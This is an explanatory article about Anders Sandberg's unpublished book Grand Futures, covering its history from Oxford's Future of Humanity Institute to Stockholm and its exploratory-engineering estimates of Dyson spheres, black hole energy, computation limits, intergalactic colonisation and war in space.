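# Anders Sandberg's Grand Futures project, from Oxford to the Mimir Center

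## The book, its institutions and its publication status

*Grand Futures* is an unpublished book by the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg about what a civilisation could achieve within the laws of physics if it survived, and how good its future could be. Sandberg began the book at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in April 2024, and has continued it at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. As of December 2026, nobody has announced a publisher or a publication date, and there is no public draft.

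The manuscript is private, so outsiders know it only from Sandberg's interviews and talks and from the remarks of a few people who have read parts of it. He has also published papers on some of the same subjects, and anyone can check the calculations in them. A podcast remark about a draft chapter is weaker evidence, because it mostly shows what Sandberg thinks he can establish.

Sandberg earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience at Stockholm University and joined Oxford's philosophy faculty in 2006, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Anders Sandberg*. At FHI he worked on unlikely catastrophes, the capabilities of technologies that don't exist yet, and the very distant future. The public may know him best for calculating what would happen if the Earth turned into blueberries.

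### What the book is about

The fullest public description of the draft is Rob Wiblin's interview with Sandberg on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. In it, Sandberg says he wants to find the limits on what a maturing civilisation could do. He asks how rich its members could become, how sustainably they could live on Earth, whether they could settle the solar system, the galaxy or other galaxies, what would stop them, and how much energy and computation the universe allows. He uses exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics would allow a machine or system to do, without claiming that anyone can build it now or ever will. He hopes the book will also serve as a reference work, so that a science fiction author who needs the performance of a wormhole can look it up in a table in chapter 20.

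Sandberg maps what people in the far future could do and asks how close the limits are. He doesn't mean any of this as a forecast, since nobody knows what goals those people will have. The futures he described to Wiblin vary enormously in size. In one, humans turn themselves into software and run indefinitely on computers under solar panels that cover part of the Sahara. He thinks this future is slightly unlikely to last, because somebody would eventually get curious about space. In another, humanity's descendants spread across galaxies and, once the stars have burned out, live on the energy of matter spiralling into black holes. He also asks social questions, such as whether a person could make a contract for a wake-up call in a billion years and trust others to keep it.

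The place of value in the book is less settled. In an early blog post, *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, Sandberg said the project had two tasks, to outline what is physically possible and to explore what makes a future good. He listed eight kinds of good future, among them mere survival, a quiet and just life on Earth, the abolition of suffering, and thought far beyond what humans can now conceive. He did not claim to know which goals were right. He proposed working out what each would require, since a civilisation devoted to tending Earth's biosphere might take on vast engineering works and still never settle another star. By 2023, he told Wiblin, he was mostly looking at the physics and was leaving the meaning of "good" and "grand" until relatively late in the book. Wiblin, who had read parts of the draft, found them heavy on physics, engineering and chemistry.

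Much of Sandberg's other research concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. When journalists ask how he sleeps at night, he says quite well, partly because he is doing his share to reduce the risk. He told 80,000 Hours that the deeper reason is optimism. He argued that people have to be hopeful about the future to want to save it, and that if the future could be very grand, they have a very good reason to save it. The first claim is too strong if taken literally, since someone could work to prevent a nuclear war purely for the sake of people alive today. The second requires only that a large and good future would add to the reasons for avoiding catastrophe. People dispute whether it adds enough to make the book useful now.

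Sandberg is optimistic, but not confident that things will go well. In *A somewhat delayed annual review*, a blog post looking back at 2025, he put his "P(doom)", the probability of a catastrophic outcome from AI, at 10%, with a wide margin of other bad futures around it. He thinks most of that risk comes from human society breaking apart under the sudden power of new technologies, and less from AI systems with the wrong goals.

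### From a Dutch beach to 1,400 pages

Sandberg began the book during a hailstorm in November 2016, when he was in the Netherlands to give a talk at a motivational meeting for a leadership school. The theme of the day was "What's your vision?", and the organisers sent participants on silent walks along the beach to think about theirs, whether it was a start-up or a non-profit. Sandberg realised that his research was scattered over many topics, and that he could either keep spreading it across papers or try to put it together in one book. He started sketching chapters that afternoon.

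Sandberg then spent some time listing every chapter such a book might contain, and wrote the first one, by his own recollection, probably the next year. Friends who saw the plan told him to cut the first third, which was about how to solve all the world's present problems. They said it was a book in itself and that he was not going to write it. He cut it, so the existing project is two-thirds of a larger one that he thinks he would probably never have finished. It assumes that humanity has already got through its current difficulties, which is easy to forget when reading his more spectacular claims. How likely humanity is to get that far is a separate question, and most of his answer would have belonged in the part he cut.

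Even the shortened plan kept growing. Sandberg expected the early chapter on material wealth to be a relatively straightforward account of the physical limits to manufacturing and energy production on a finite planet. In *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, a Future of Life Institute interview from around the middle of 2025, he explained that he also had to cover economics and psychology. Wealthy people spend much of their money on services, so the chapter had to include those as well as physical goods. Cheap manufacturing can produce any number of villas on Lake Como, but only one can have the best view. And if people want wealth because they expect it to make them happy, the chapter also has to address happiness. He called the result more unwieldy, and more exciting, than he had planned.

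His working habits probably also contribute to the length. At a conference in Cambridge in 2023, in a live conversation that the podcast Hear This Idea published as *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023), he said that he doesn't rank the world's problems and start with the most important. He hears about something, gets enormously curious, and jumps to another project when he tires of it. This is a good way to collect material for a book about everything that physics permits, but less clearly a good way to finish one. His projects that spring included the ethics of engineering volcanoes, and the question of why food taboos in Myanmar treat pigeon with pumpkin as deadly when people elsewhere mostly consider taboo combinations only unhealthy or disgusting.

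By 2023 the draft had reached 1,400 pages, according to Wiblin's interview with Sandberg, published on 6 October 2023 as 80,000 Hours' *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilisations age* (2023). The count is slightly older, because Wiblin wrote on 28 July, in *I'm interviewing Anders Sandberg about 'Grand Futures'* (2023), that the interview would take place the following week. The interviewer in 2025 repeated the number, adding that it was right when he last checked. The only public measure of the manuscript's size is therefore more than three years old, and Sandberg has since spoken of new references and material he wants to add.

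### The end of FHI and the move to Stockholm

Sandberg told Hear This Idea that he was in Oxford's philosophy department because he could get away with working on any subject there by calling it the philosophy of that subject. The arrangement was already failing when he said this. According to Sandberg's final report on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), quoted in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024), Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and the institute gradually lost its lead researchers and many of its junior ones. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Häggström, a friend of Sandberg's who says he has no inside knowledge, guesses that people who believed they were reducing the risk of human extinction came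 to neglect ordinary academic rituals, and that this damaged relations with the university.

Sandberg says he put the manuscript aside in 2023 to write another one, and he gives this, rather than the closure, as the reason the book stalled. He already had a connection to Stockholm by September 2022, when the Lifeboat Foundation reposted a speaker's biography that described him as a research associate of the Institute for Futures Studies as well as a senior research fellow at FHI.

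His base there became the Mimir Center, a research programme on the long-term future of civilisation. The Institute for Futures Studies, in *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research*, gives its dates as 2023 to 2025 and its funder as Effective Giving, a philanthropic organisation. Its principal investigator is the philosopher Joe Roussos, who took over from another philosopher, Karim Jebari. The agenda covers managing space beyond Earth, the climate crisis and planetary boundaries, social collapse and lasting disorder, relations between humans and animals, decisions under great uncertainty, and personal identity in emulated minds (minds copied from brains into software). The programme seems to be winding down, or at least to have finished its main phase. Jebari describes the centre's research in the past tense on his staff page, *Karim Jebari*, though he is still developing a board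 game within the centre to bring the findings to policymakers.

Several of those themes overlap with what Sandberg has said about *Grand Futures*, but there is little documented connection between the book and the Mimir Center. The institute's page lists Sandberg as a member of the centre and does not mention the book. On that evidence, *Grand Futures* is his own long-running project, which he brought from Oxford, and there is no good reason to call it a product of the centre.

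A project that Sandberg led in 2025, with money from the Sätila Foundation, is closer to the book in subject. According to the institute's description, *The technology futures and limits project*, it aimed to explore some of the fundamental limits of technology through mathematical modelling and case studies such as AI and whole brain emulation. It was also to include basic research on humanity's long-term options, which is close to a summary of the book. The institute again does not mention *Grand Futures*, so it is unknown whether the grant paid for any work on the manuscript.

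Sandberg is also one of sixteen participating researchers in a newer centre at the institute, *PRESCIENT* (Centre for Prediction, Research and Evaluation of Societal Consequences in Emerging New Technologies). It is led by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and the sociologist Pontus Strimling. The centre plans to combine quantitative forecasting, ethics and decision theory, policy analysis, and a laboratory where engineers build prototypes. It will study jobs, inequality, government and safety over the coming decades, with AI as the main case. These topics are far from the book's discussion of moving galaxies, which suggests that his current employer's interests only partly overlap with the book.

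### The book that came first

Sandberg set *Grand Futures* aside to work on *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, a co-authored manuscript on human autonomy in an age of AI and existential risk. He told the Future of Life Institute that it felt more urgent and put its length at 600 pages. It took up much of his time in 2025 as well.

A talk abstract, Foresight Institute's *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, sets out the argument. People have limited minds and find it hard to coordinate, so societies have evolved institutions, such as queues, markets and laws, that do part of the thinking for them. These institutions have always depended on individuals acting for themselves. But if institutions are extensions of human thought, software can extend it too, and AI may come to do more and more of the work. Individual autonomy would then no longer be necessary for material welfare, and the book is about how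 people might keep it anyway.

This sounds rather like part of the abandoned first third. A civilisation would have to solve present-day problems such as coordination before it could attempt anything grand, and in the blog post on kinds of future Sandberg had already named better coordination as something to work on now. The parallel may be accidental, but it makes the long interruption look less like a change of subject.

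In the 2025 interview he said that he was "rebooting" *Grand Futures*. He saw some advantages in the pause, since he had learned to write better, science had moved on, and he now had many more people who could help him check that his claims were correct or at least plausible. The post *A somewhat delayed annual review* ends with an assurance that he is working on the book.

### Writing a long book while AI advances

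The Future of Life Institute's *Anders Sandberg on Grand Futures and the Limits of Physics* (2022) spends nearly six minutes on its first topic, whether it makes sense to write long books now. The question is awkward for a project that has already taken ten years, and it has become harder since the episode appeared in December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. An AI system might make a survey of physical limits obsolete before it was published, or might write a better one.

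Sandberg's later remarks about AI are mostly practical, and suggest that it makes a long book easier to finish. When he first asked AI systems to develop a paragraph of the draft, the results were nonsense. Later results were plausible but wrong, which was worse because checking them took more time than the help saved. By mid-2025 he found the systems useful for tracking down obscure literature. He could describe a vague area of research, learn what specialists call it, and start reading the main papers. He looked forward to he and his human assistants all having AI assistants for writing and fact-checking.

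Whether AI makes the book pointless depends partly on how fast it could complete science, which Sandberg has tried to model in the draft itself. In the models he described to 80,000 Hours, AI systems do research, and their discoveries help to build more such systems. If that feedback is strong enough, research accelerates without limit and reaches everything knowable in a finite time. But scientific problems may also get harder as the easy ones run out, and if the difficulty rises quickly enough, progress slows to gradual growth that could keep researchers busy for a billion years. The strength of the feedback and the rise in difficulty are independent, and Sandberg sees no reason why they should match. The exercise left him more confused than before. He expects fully general AI to arrive later than most people around him think, which would give him somewhat more time to write, but he has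 little confidence in any date.

### Attention before publication

The book is unpublished and has had no reviews or other public critical reading, but it has been discussed a great deal. In October 2020 Gus Docker posted a three-hour interview, *New 3 hour podcast with Anders Sandberg about Grand Futures*, which covered topics from humanity's poor record on coordination to whether humanity should expand into space before it has solved ethics. Docker discussed the manuscript again as host of the 2025 episode and called it wonderful. Wiblin was also enthusiastic and predicted that it might launch a thousand science fiction novels, but he admitted that he had not read the whole draft.

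Sandberg has also presented parts of the material in talks. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes advanced technologies, hosted an online talk on post-scarcity civilisations for which he chose material from the book, and in 2024 he gave *The Path to Grand Futures* at one of its meetings in Europe. At another in 2026, he spoke about how fast humanity could build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors around a star that captures most of its light. Nearly all of these hosts belong to circles that already take the far future seriously, such as effective altruism and technological futurism, and they tend to ask him to explain his ideas more than they challenge them. One of the more sceptical questions on record came from a listener to 80,000 Hours, who wondered whether the project was mostly a fun exercise that would interest people a million years from now.

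At least one part of the work has been published separately. While calculating how a civilisation might move galaxies, which could take a billion years, Sandberg began to doubt that any society would last long enough to finish. He collected data on how long past civilisations had survived, and the resulting chapter, "The Lifespan of Civilizations", came out in an academic volume while *Grand Futures* was still in draft.

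## Limits set by energy, matter and computation

Sandberg's claims about what physics permits rest on exploratory engineering, a term coined by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. Sandberg told Hear This Idea that he starts with the materials that could exist in this universe, applies well-understood physics, adds a safety factor where he is unsure, and ignores the cost. An ordinary engineer starts with a budget and the materials on sale. Sandberg's designs might look crude to future engineers, but they only have to show that something with a given capability could exist.

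One of his examples is a solid-fuel moon rocket that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the late 1930s. As he remembers it, the crew would have come down in Lake Tanganyika. After the war the society updated the design using lessons from Germany's V-2 rockets. Apollo looked different, but the society was right that a rocket could take people to the Moon and back. A book review on Fourmilab gives the similar example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who had shown by 1903 that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, although he had no idea how to build the engines. But people picked these cases after the fact, and paper designs that looked sound and then failed are easier to forget, so a couple of famous successes are weak evidence of how often the method works.

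A design that works on paper sets a lower bound on what a mature civilisation could do, and such a civilisation could probably do more. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) presents the method in these terms. Sandberg also derives upper bounds from physical constants and checks whether particular designs stay within them. An upper bound may be far above anything that anyone could build, so it matters a lot whether a given number is an upper or a lower bound.

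Neither kind gives a date, which is the main difference from forecasting. In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but points out that it fits very different histories. Technology could keep growing at its present rate for a few centuries until it hits the limits, or it could grow at a tenth of that rate for millennia. Sandberg acknowledges that he and other futurists of the 1990s expected nanotechnology to arrive quickly and open up space. Instead, nanotechnology stalled, private companies built cheaper rockets without it, and the jump in AI around 2012 surprised the futurists.

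Unlike a science fiction writer, who can declare that a ship has a star drive, an exploratory engineer has to derive the drive's performance from physics that experiments have already confirmed. Parts of the draft aren't exploratory engineering by Sandberg's own definition. He says he spends quite a lot of pages on faster-than-light transport and doesn't rule out wormholes, though he doubts that our universe works that way.

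### Chemical bonds as a ceiling

When 80,000 Hours asked Sandberg about shielding a fast spacecraft from dust, he reasoned from the strength of chemical bonds, and he called this a typical move in the book. A solid is only as strong as the bonds between its atoms, and chemists know how strong those are. Carbon monoxide has the strongest chemical bond, but it is useless for building because the molecule hardly bonds to anything else. Diamond comes fairly close to the limit.

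Breaking every bond in a kilogram of diamond takes about 60 million joules. A kilogram of dust carries that much kinetic energy at 11 kilometres per second, and more than seven million times as much at a tenth of the speed of light. At that higher speed, a milligram of dust would hit with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT. No material held together by chemical bonds is tough enough to withstand that, so the designer has to add sacrificial shielding, send spare ships, or reduce the speed.

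This ceiling applies only to ordinary matter. Physicists have disagreed about whether the magnetic fields on neutron stars could pull iron atoms into far stronger chains. Sandberg doesn't expect much help from neutron star matter or quark matter, since neither looks stable without enormous pressure.

### Collecting a star's output

A Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors around the Sun, could gather nearly 4 × 10²⁶ watts, or about twenty trillion times what humanity uses today. Sandberg thinks mirrors focusing light onto heat engines would make better collectors than solar panels, because they can use more of the sunlight.

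A heat engine also needs a cold side, and the colder it is, the larger the share of heat the engine can turn into work. In space, waste heat can only be radiated away, and the heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. A sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit would have to be at about 394 K (121 °C) to radiate the Sun's whole output. At half that temperature, it would need sixteen times the area. An efficient design therefore needs a cooling system much larger than its collectors, and something to carry the heat outward. When Sandberg did this calculation for the book, he found he needed 27 Jupiter masses of hydrogen.

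The Sun's planets have a combined mass of about 1.4 Jupiters. Sandberg concluded that the design was useless unless somebody could import Jupiters very cheaply, which sounded implausible to him. He gave no temperatures or flow rates in the interview, so it is hard to tell how much mass a better cooling system would save. His conclusion also tacitly assumes that the builders can't mine the Sun, which contains about a thousand Jupiter masses, mostly hydrogen.

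A less efficient sphere would need much less material, and Sandberg imagines future engineers arguing over which to build. Some would want the most energy, and others the highest efficiency or the least material. He thinks none of them would be wrong, because the best design depends on what their society wants. A narrower question can have a single answer. There is probably one material that conducts electricity best at 200 K, and a future textbook could list it, though an engineer might still reject it as too expensive. A table of Dyson spheres would need a goal listed beside every entry, which makes the reference work Sandberg has in mind harder to write.

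### Energy after the stars

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculated in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a star like the Sun radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. They also estimated that a large supercluster of galaxies is, by mass, about 0.001% planets and other solid bodies, 0.8% stars, 14% gas and 85% dark matter. The energy available to a civilisation therefore depends mostly on which of these it can use, and nobody yet knows what dark matter is.

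Once the stars have burned out, some hydrogen will remain in brown dwarfs, objects too light to have become stars. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that a civilisation could mine this hydrogen for fusion reactors, or drop it onto a white dwarf and let it fuse there. However, a white dwarf that gains too much mass explodes as a supernova.

Sandberg prefers black holes as an energy source. Matter around a black hole forms a disk, and friction heats the disk until it glows. As the matter radiates energy, it spirals inward until it reaches the last stable orbit and falls in. A very large Dyson sphere around the disk could collect the radiation. Any matter can serve as fuel, including burnt-out stars.

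Sandberg puts the yield at almost 40% of the fuel's mass-energy for a rapidly spinning hole. For one kilogram, whose total mass-energy is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, the comparison with fusion looks like this:

| Process | Share of mass-energy released | Energy from 1 kg | Time for a one-gigawatt power station to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fusing into helium | 0.7% | 6.3 × 10¹⁴ J | About a week |
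| Matter falling into a black hole with no spin | 5.7% | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ J | About two months |
| Matter falling into a fast-spinning black hole (Sandberg's figure) | 40% | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ J | About 14 months |

The fusion figure follows from the masses, since four hydrogen atoms weigh 0.7% more than the helium atom they turn into. Sandberg's black hole figure is near the top of the possible range. General relativity gives a maximum of 1 − 1/√3, or about 42%, for a hole with the greatest possible spin, because spin lets matter orbit closer in before it falls. But the physicist Kip Thorne calculated in 1974 that a hole drawing matter from a disk stops spinning up slightly short of that maximum, because it also absorbs some of the disk's light. This reduces the yield to about 30%, which is still more than forty times the yield from fusion, so the correction doesn't undermine Sandberg's preference for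 black holes.

He also describes a faster method, which physicists call a black hole bomb. Light that passes a spinning black hole in the right way gains energy from the hole's spin. Mirrors all around the hole would send the light past it repeatedly, strengthening it each time. Sandberg thinks the energy could build up so quickly that no normal material would contain it, which means the limit set by chemical bonds applies here too.

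### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In many of the futures Sandberg considers, energy matters because computation requires it. Physics sets a minimum energy for one step, erasing a bit, which resets a memory cell to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. This reduces the cell's disorder, so by the second law of thermodynamics the disorder of its surroundings must increase by at least as much. If the surroundings are at temperature T, the erasure must release at least kT ln 2 of heat into them, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. Physicists call this minimum Landauer's limit.

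Erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, about 300 K. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of the radiation that fills space today, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, a hundred times less. The kilogram of matter falling into Sandberg's black hole would release enough energy for about 10³⁷ erasures at room temperature and 10³⁹ at 3 K.

A computer can avoid much of this energy use. It can keep every intermediate result, copy out the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. In principle, such reversible computing needs almost no energy. But a real machine makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, so even an ideal civilisation would have to use some energy to compute.

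### Whether to wait for a colder universe

Sandberg wrote the 2017 paper with Stuart Armstrong, a colleague at FHI, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. It grew out of the question behind *Grand Futures*, which is what the best possible outcome for a civilisation would be. The universe cools as it expands, so if erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should save its energy and wait. Sandberg and his colleagues call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. They suggest it might also explain why we see no aliens, since the aliens could be asleep.

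The background temperature will stop falling at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, because the accelerating expansion of the universe produces faint radiation at that temperature. The universe reaches that floor in around 1.4 trillion years, when a joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. By this reckoning, using the mass of the Earth then would power more computation than using the entire observable universe today.

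The headline figure is too high even on the paper's own terms. Near the minimum temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. The paper's more realistic version runs at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin, which the universe reaches in about 270 billion years. At that temperature, a joule allows around 300 million times as much computation as it does today. The civilisation would also take more than 10⁴⁴ years to use up its fuel, and protons may decay long before that.

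In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) objected that there is nothing to gain today by waiting. Bennett had worked out much of the theory of reversible computing in the 1970s, and Hanson is the economist who criticised Drexler. Sandberg confirmed to them that their summary of his argument was fair.

They argue that a civilisation can put its disorder somewhere other than the background radiation. Heat flowing from a hot block to a cold one can drive an engine that erases bits, and the cold block absorbs the disorder until the two reach the same temperature. The number of erasures depends only on how much more disorder the blocks could hold at the start, not on the temperature of the background. The present universe is full of hot and cold things that could serve as blocks. A civilisation could use them now without giving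 up anything later, as long as it didn't let the disorder leak into space.

Bennett and colleagues do find a situation in which waiting increases the number of possible erasures. Once everything within reach has settled to one temperature, the only temperature difference left to exploit is the one between that matter and the cooling background. The number of possible erasures is then proportional to r − 1 − ln r, where r is the temperature of the matter divided by that of the background. At r = 10 this is 6.7, and at r = 100 it is about 94, so waiting for the background to become ten times colder yields fourteen times as many erasures. A civilisation that starts at r = 10 and runs its heat engine continuously while the background cools gets hardly more than the first 6.7, because it uses up each small temperature difference before a large one can build up.

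Even then, the falling temperature gives a civilization a reason to expand rather than sleep. The civilization could enclose some of the background radiation in a large box and use that as a new cold block, then build more boxes until it had used all the matter it could reach.

Bennett and colleagues seem clearly right about the timing, which makes aestivation a much weaker explanation for the missing aliens. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would have good reason to start now rather than wait, if only because the stars are wasting a resource it could use. The objection is less serious for the idea that a very cold universe could support an immense amount of computation. Bennett and colleagues accept that the advantage appears in their simple model of the late universe, but doubt that it would hold in a more realistic one, where the radiation becomes extremely thin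 and insulation is never perfect. Sandberg's large number may therefore still be useful as a very uncertain upper limit.

### Where the method can fail

Any of these results could be wrong if the physics behind them is wrong. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that the draft has a big chapter on this, in which he changes one theory at a time and looks at how much else changes. A small error in general relativity would probably change little about black holes. An error in Landauer's limit would matter far more to his argument. Faster-than-light travel would change nearly everything, because it would also allow time travel, and a computer could then send its answers back to the moment it started.

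This check is sensible, but it covers only the mistakes Sandberg can think of. The upper limits are probably more likely to be overturned than the designs, since a single unknown effect could provide a way around one. Designs that stay within well-tested conditions are safer because any new theory has to agree with the old one under those conditions.

A machine might also obey every law of physics and still be impossible to make. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) treats how well a product would perform and whether it could be made as separate issues, and has a chapter on possible paths to molecular manufacturing. Sandberg says Drexler chose diamond parts because they were easy to calculate, and that proteins may be a more practical way to start. The physics was disputed too. In a public debate with Drexler from 2001 to 2003, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that machines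 for assembling molecules atom by atom could never work, whereas Hanson thinks physical law plainly allows such manufacturing.

The aestivation paper also makes an ordinary mistake, understating the energy in diamond's bonds by a factor of several hundred. The error doesn't weaken the argument, because it makes the imagined computer memory look less secure than it would be, but it went uncorrected in a published paper with three authors. Sandberg says the much longer draft would probably need "a small army" of fact checkers.

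Sandberg himself rejects some proposals for mining stars, in which a ring orbits the star and long cables hang down from it to pump up the gas. When he checked the calculations in papers on the idea, he didn't believe the numbers, and he remarked that he was saying this as someone who talks about rearranging galaxies. His doubts matter for the Dyson sphere, because mining the Sun is the obvious way to get 27 Jupiter masses of hydrogen. They also conflict slightly with the 2017 paper, which treats stars as a plausible source of material without explaining how anyone would extract it. In the interview he didn't name the papers or say which step he thinks fails, so his rejection is as hard to check as the cooling calculation.

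## Spreading through space and lasting for billions of years

In *Eternity in six hours*, published three years before Sandberg began the book, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that a much cruder Dyson sphere than the one that needed 27 Jupiters would be enough to start settling other galaxies. A civilisation would take Mercury apart, build solar collectors from it, and then need at most six hours of the Sun's output to launch probes at every galaxy it could reach.

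### From Mercury to four billion galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature. Acorns and bacteria copy themselves, so machines could too. They also assume that people can automate any task, so a job isn't impossible just because it is enormous.

The builders start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use a tenth of the energy to throw material into space, and the rest goes to processing or is lost as waste. Half the material is usable for collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit around the Sun. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years, and most of it leaves in the last four. Half its mass would make an iron shell half a millimetre thick at Mercury's distance from the Sun, which is more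 than thick enough for mirrors.

The collectors then power electromagnetic guns, which fire self-replicating probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination). The part that does the copying weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this figure partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. The probe needs fuel to stop but not to launch, and this fuel makes up most of its mass.

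| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The six-hour figure depends heavily on the mass of the payload. A detailed design from 1980 used a self-copying machine weighing 500 tonnes. With that payload, the same launches would take about 900 to 11,000 years of sunlight, which is still short compared with journeys of billions of years.

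The 31-year estimate looks much less secure because of waste heat. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling Mercury's core might be difficult, but they leave heat out of the timetable. Lifting the whole planet takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and on their assumptions processing and waste use nine times as much. If most of that energy turned into heat on the planet, evenly over 31 years, Mercury's surface would have to be above 7,000 K to radiate it away, hotter than the Sun's surface. Keeping it at 1,000 K would make the job take something like 100,000 years.

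The online essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers the extreme case of aiming the Sun's entire output at Mercury. The planet would reach 97,000 K and boil away into space without any mining, but only someone who already had a Dyson sphere could do this. Bigger radiators would help, and mining asteroids instead might too.

A delay of 100,000 years makes no difference to the case for reaching other galaxies. It matters a lot to people who expect Dyson spheres within a few years of AI taking over AI research, a claim that Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) treats as needing harder thought about construction. Sandberg returned to the subject in London in June 2026, with a talk called *How Fast Can We Build a Dyson Sphere?*

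### Dust

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust as one of the two weakest points in their design, along with the efficiency of the rockets. They assume that a probe can survive the energy of a grenade blast. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits that hard. The number of probes needed for one to arrive, on average, is

R = exp(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section (one square centimetre, folded up for the journey) and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the most distant galaxies R is about 31, so they send 40 and say that this guarantees an arrival. It doesn't. If each probe has a one in 31 chance, all 40 fail about a quarter of the time. Sending 140 would bring that down to 1%, at three and a half times the energy.

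Because the formula is exponential, a mistake about the dust could require far more probes. With ten times as many dangerous grains, the farthest galaxies would need around 700 trillion probes each. But by Armstrong and Sandberg's own formula, the roughly four million galaxies within a tenth of the maximum distance would be as easy to reach as the farthest galaxies were before. So they seem too pessimistic when they say that getting beyond our local group of galaxies would become problematic.

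Nobody knows how many larger dust grains lie between galaxies. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that they are very hard to observe, whereas astronomers can see fine dust because it has so much surface area. There is much more matter inside the Milky Way, and "Eternity in Six Hours" (2013) says that launching straight from the Sun may not be feasible. The probes might first have to set up staging posts outside the galaxy, each with its own source of power.

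### Deadlines, and how to steer a star

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything launched from here to reach them. Sandberg says that in a few hundred billion years, no other cluster of galaxies will be within reach. With the cosmological figures in the 2013 paper, a civilisation that launches at nearly the speed of light is already losing roughly one of several billion reachable galaxies for every year it waits. This is a weak reason to hurry, since a century of extra caution would mean losing about a hundred galaxies.

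The Milky Way will start merging with the Andromeda galaxy in about 5 billion years. Over about 10²⁰ years, chance encounters between stars will throw some out into empty space and send others towards the central black hole, until hardly any of the galaxy is left.

In the draft, Sandberg works out how to prevent this with aluminium foil, which he chose because it makes the calculation easy, not because it is the best method. Engineers would place a vast number of thin mirrors on one side of a star. Starlight pushes the mirrors outward and gravity pulls them inward, so they hover if the two forces are carefully balanced. The mirrors reflect the light toward the other side of the star, so the star and its mirrors slowly drift in the direction of the mirrored side.

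The push is so small that even if all the Sun's light went in one direction, the Sun would gain only about 20 metres per second in a million years. But the distance it moves grows with the square of the time. After ten million years it would be about three light years off its old course, nearly the distance to the nearest star. That is enough to arrange a close pass with another star, whose gravity can change the Sun's speed by tens of kilometres per second. Sandberg thinks a civilisation could rearrange the whole galaxy in a few hundred million years by repeating this, with constant corrections. It could also guide the merger with Andromeda so that stars pair up and store the energy of the collision in their orbits.

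### Whether distance makes war harder

The engineers would have to agree on where the stars should go, and a civilisation spread over thousands of light years might go to war instead. In the same draft, Sandberg claims that distance favours defenders as long as they can move.

His example is a Dyson sphere covered in lasers, which could boil a planet many light years away. A planet is an easy target because anyone can calculate where it will be. A spacecraft ten light years away is much harder to hit, because the attacker sees where it was ten years ago and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. If the ship changes its speed by one kilometre per second, over those 20 years it can end up 600 million kilometres from where the attacker expected. A wider beam would cover more space but would look like a bright star and do no harm.

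The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Dark Skies* (2020), and the philosopher Émile Torres, in a 2018 paper on space colonisation and suffering, argue that settling space would be a trap. Colonies would grow apart in culture, and eventually in biology, while gaining the power to destroy one another. No common government could keep the peace over such distances, and a colony that couldn't tell what its neighbours intended would have a reason to strike first. Sandberg knows this argument, though he didn't name Deudney or Torres in the interview, and doesn't think it is valid.

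Sandberg's answer is good for fleets but poor for Earth, which can't dodge. It also doesn't help much with the early period, when everyone still lives close together. He accepts that lasers, missiles and debris make Earth orbit very dangerous, and he suspects that better spacecraft could later make individual solar systems vulnerable again. He also hasn't worked out what the best possible guided missile could do. The weapons that worry him most are computer viruses and persuasive ideas, which travel at the speed of light and which a ship can't avoid by moving. Deudney and Torres seem to have the better case for the first few centuries, and Sandberg for the very long run.

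Karim Jebari of the Mimir Center and Andrea Asker discuss a similar trap between humans and aliens in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024). If two civilisations were alone, fear might lead either to attack first. But finding one alien civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many others unseen. An attacker would then risk retaliation from any that noticed, so holding back becomes safer. The argument might also apply to human colonies, but only if there were enough of them and bystanders could tell who had attacked.

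### How long societies last

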